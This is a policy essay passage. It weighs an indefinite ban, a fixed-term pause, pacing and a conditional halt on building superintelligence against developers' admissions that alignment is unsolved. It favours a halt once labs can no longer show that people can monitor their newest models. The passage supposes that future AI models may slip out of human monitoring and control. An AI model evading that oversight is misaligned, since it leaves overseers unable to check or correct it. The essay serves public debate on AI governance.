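The admissions give the least support to an indefinite ban, because many of the developers who call alignment unsolved hope or expect to solve it. The admissions give somewhat more support to a fixed-term pause, since Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be valuable, but they give no reason to end the pause on any particular date.

Pacing follows most directly from what Pachocki and Amodei said in September 2026, since both were talking about speed. But pacing sets no point at which a lab must stop. Labs could slow down by a tenth, comply with every request, and build a superintelligence slightly later with alignment still unsolved.

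Of the four demands, a conditional halt fits the admissions best. If developers say they can't control a superintelligence, it is reasonable to forbid them to build one until they can show that they can. The halt could begin when labs can no longer show that people can monitor the models they train, rather than with the next model, with pacing until then. Lifland would stop now because he thinks the work ahead will take many years. Amodei thinks labs can continue more slowly and still keep control. The best evidence about which of them is right will be how well developers can still monitor their newest models, so outsiders need to be able to check that themselves.
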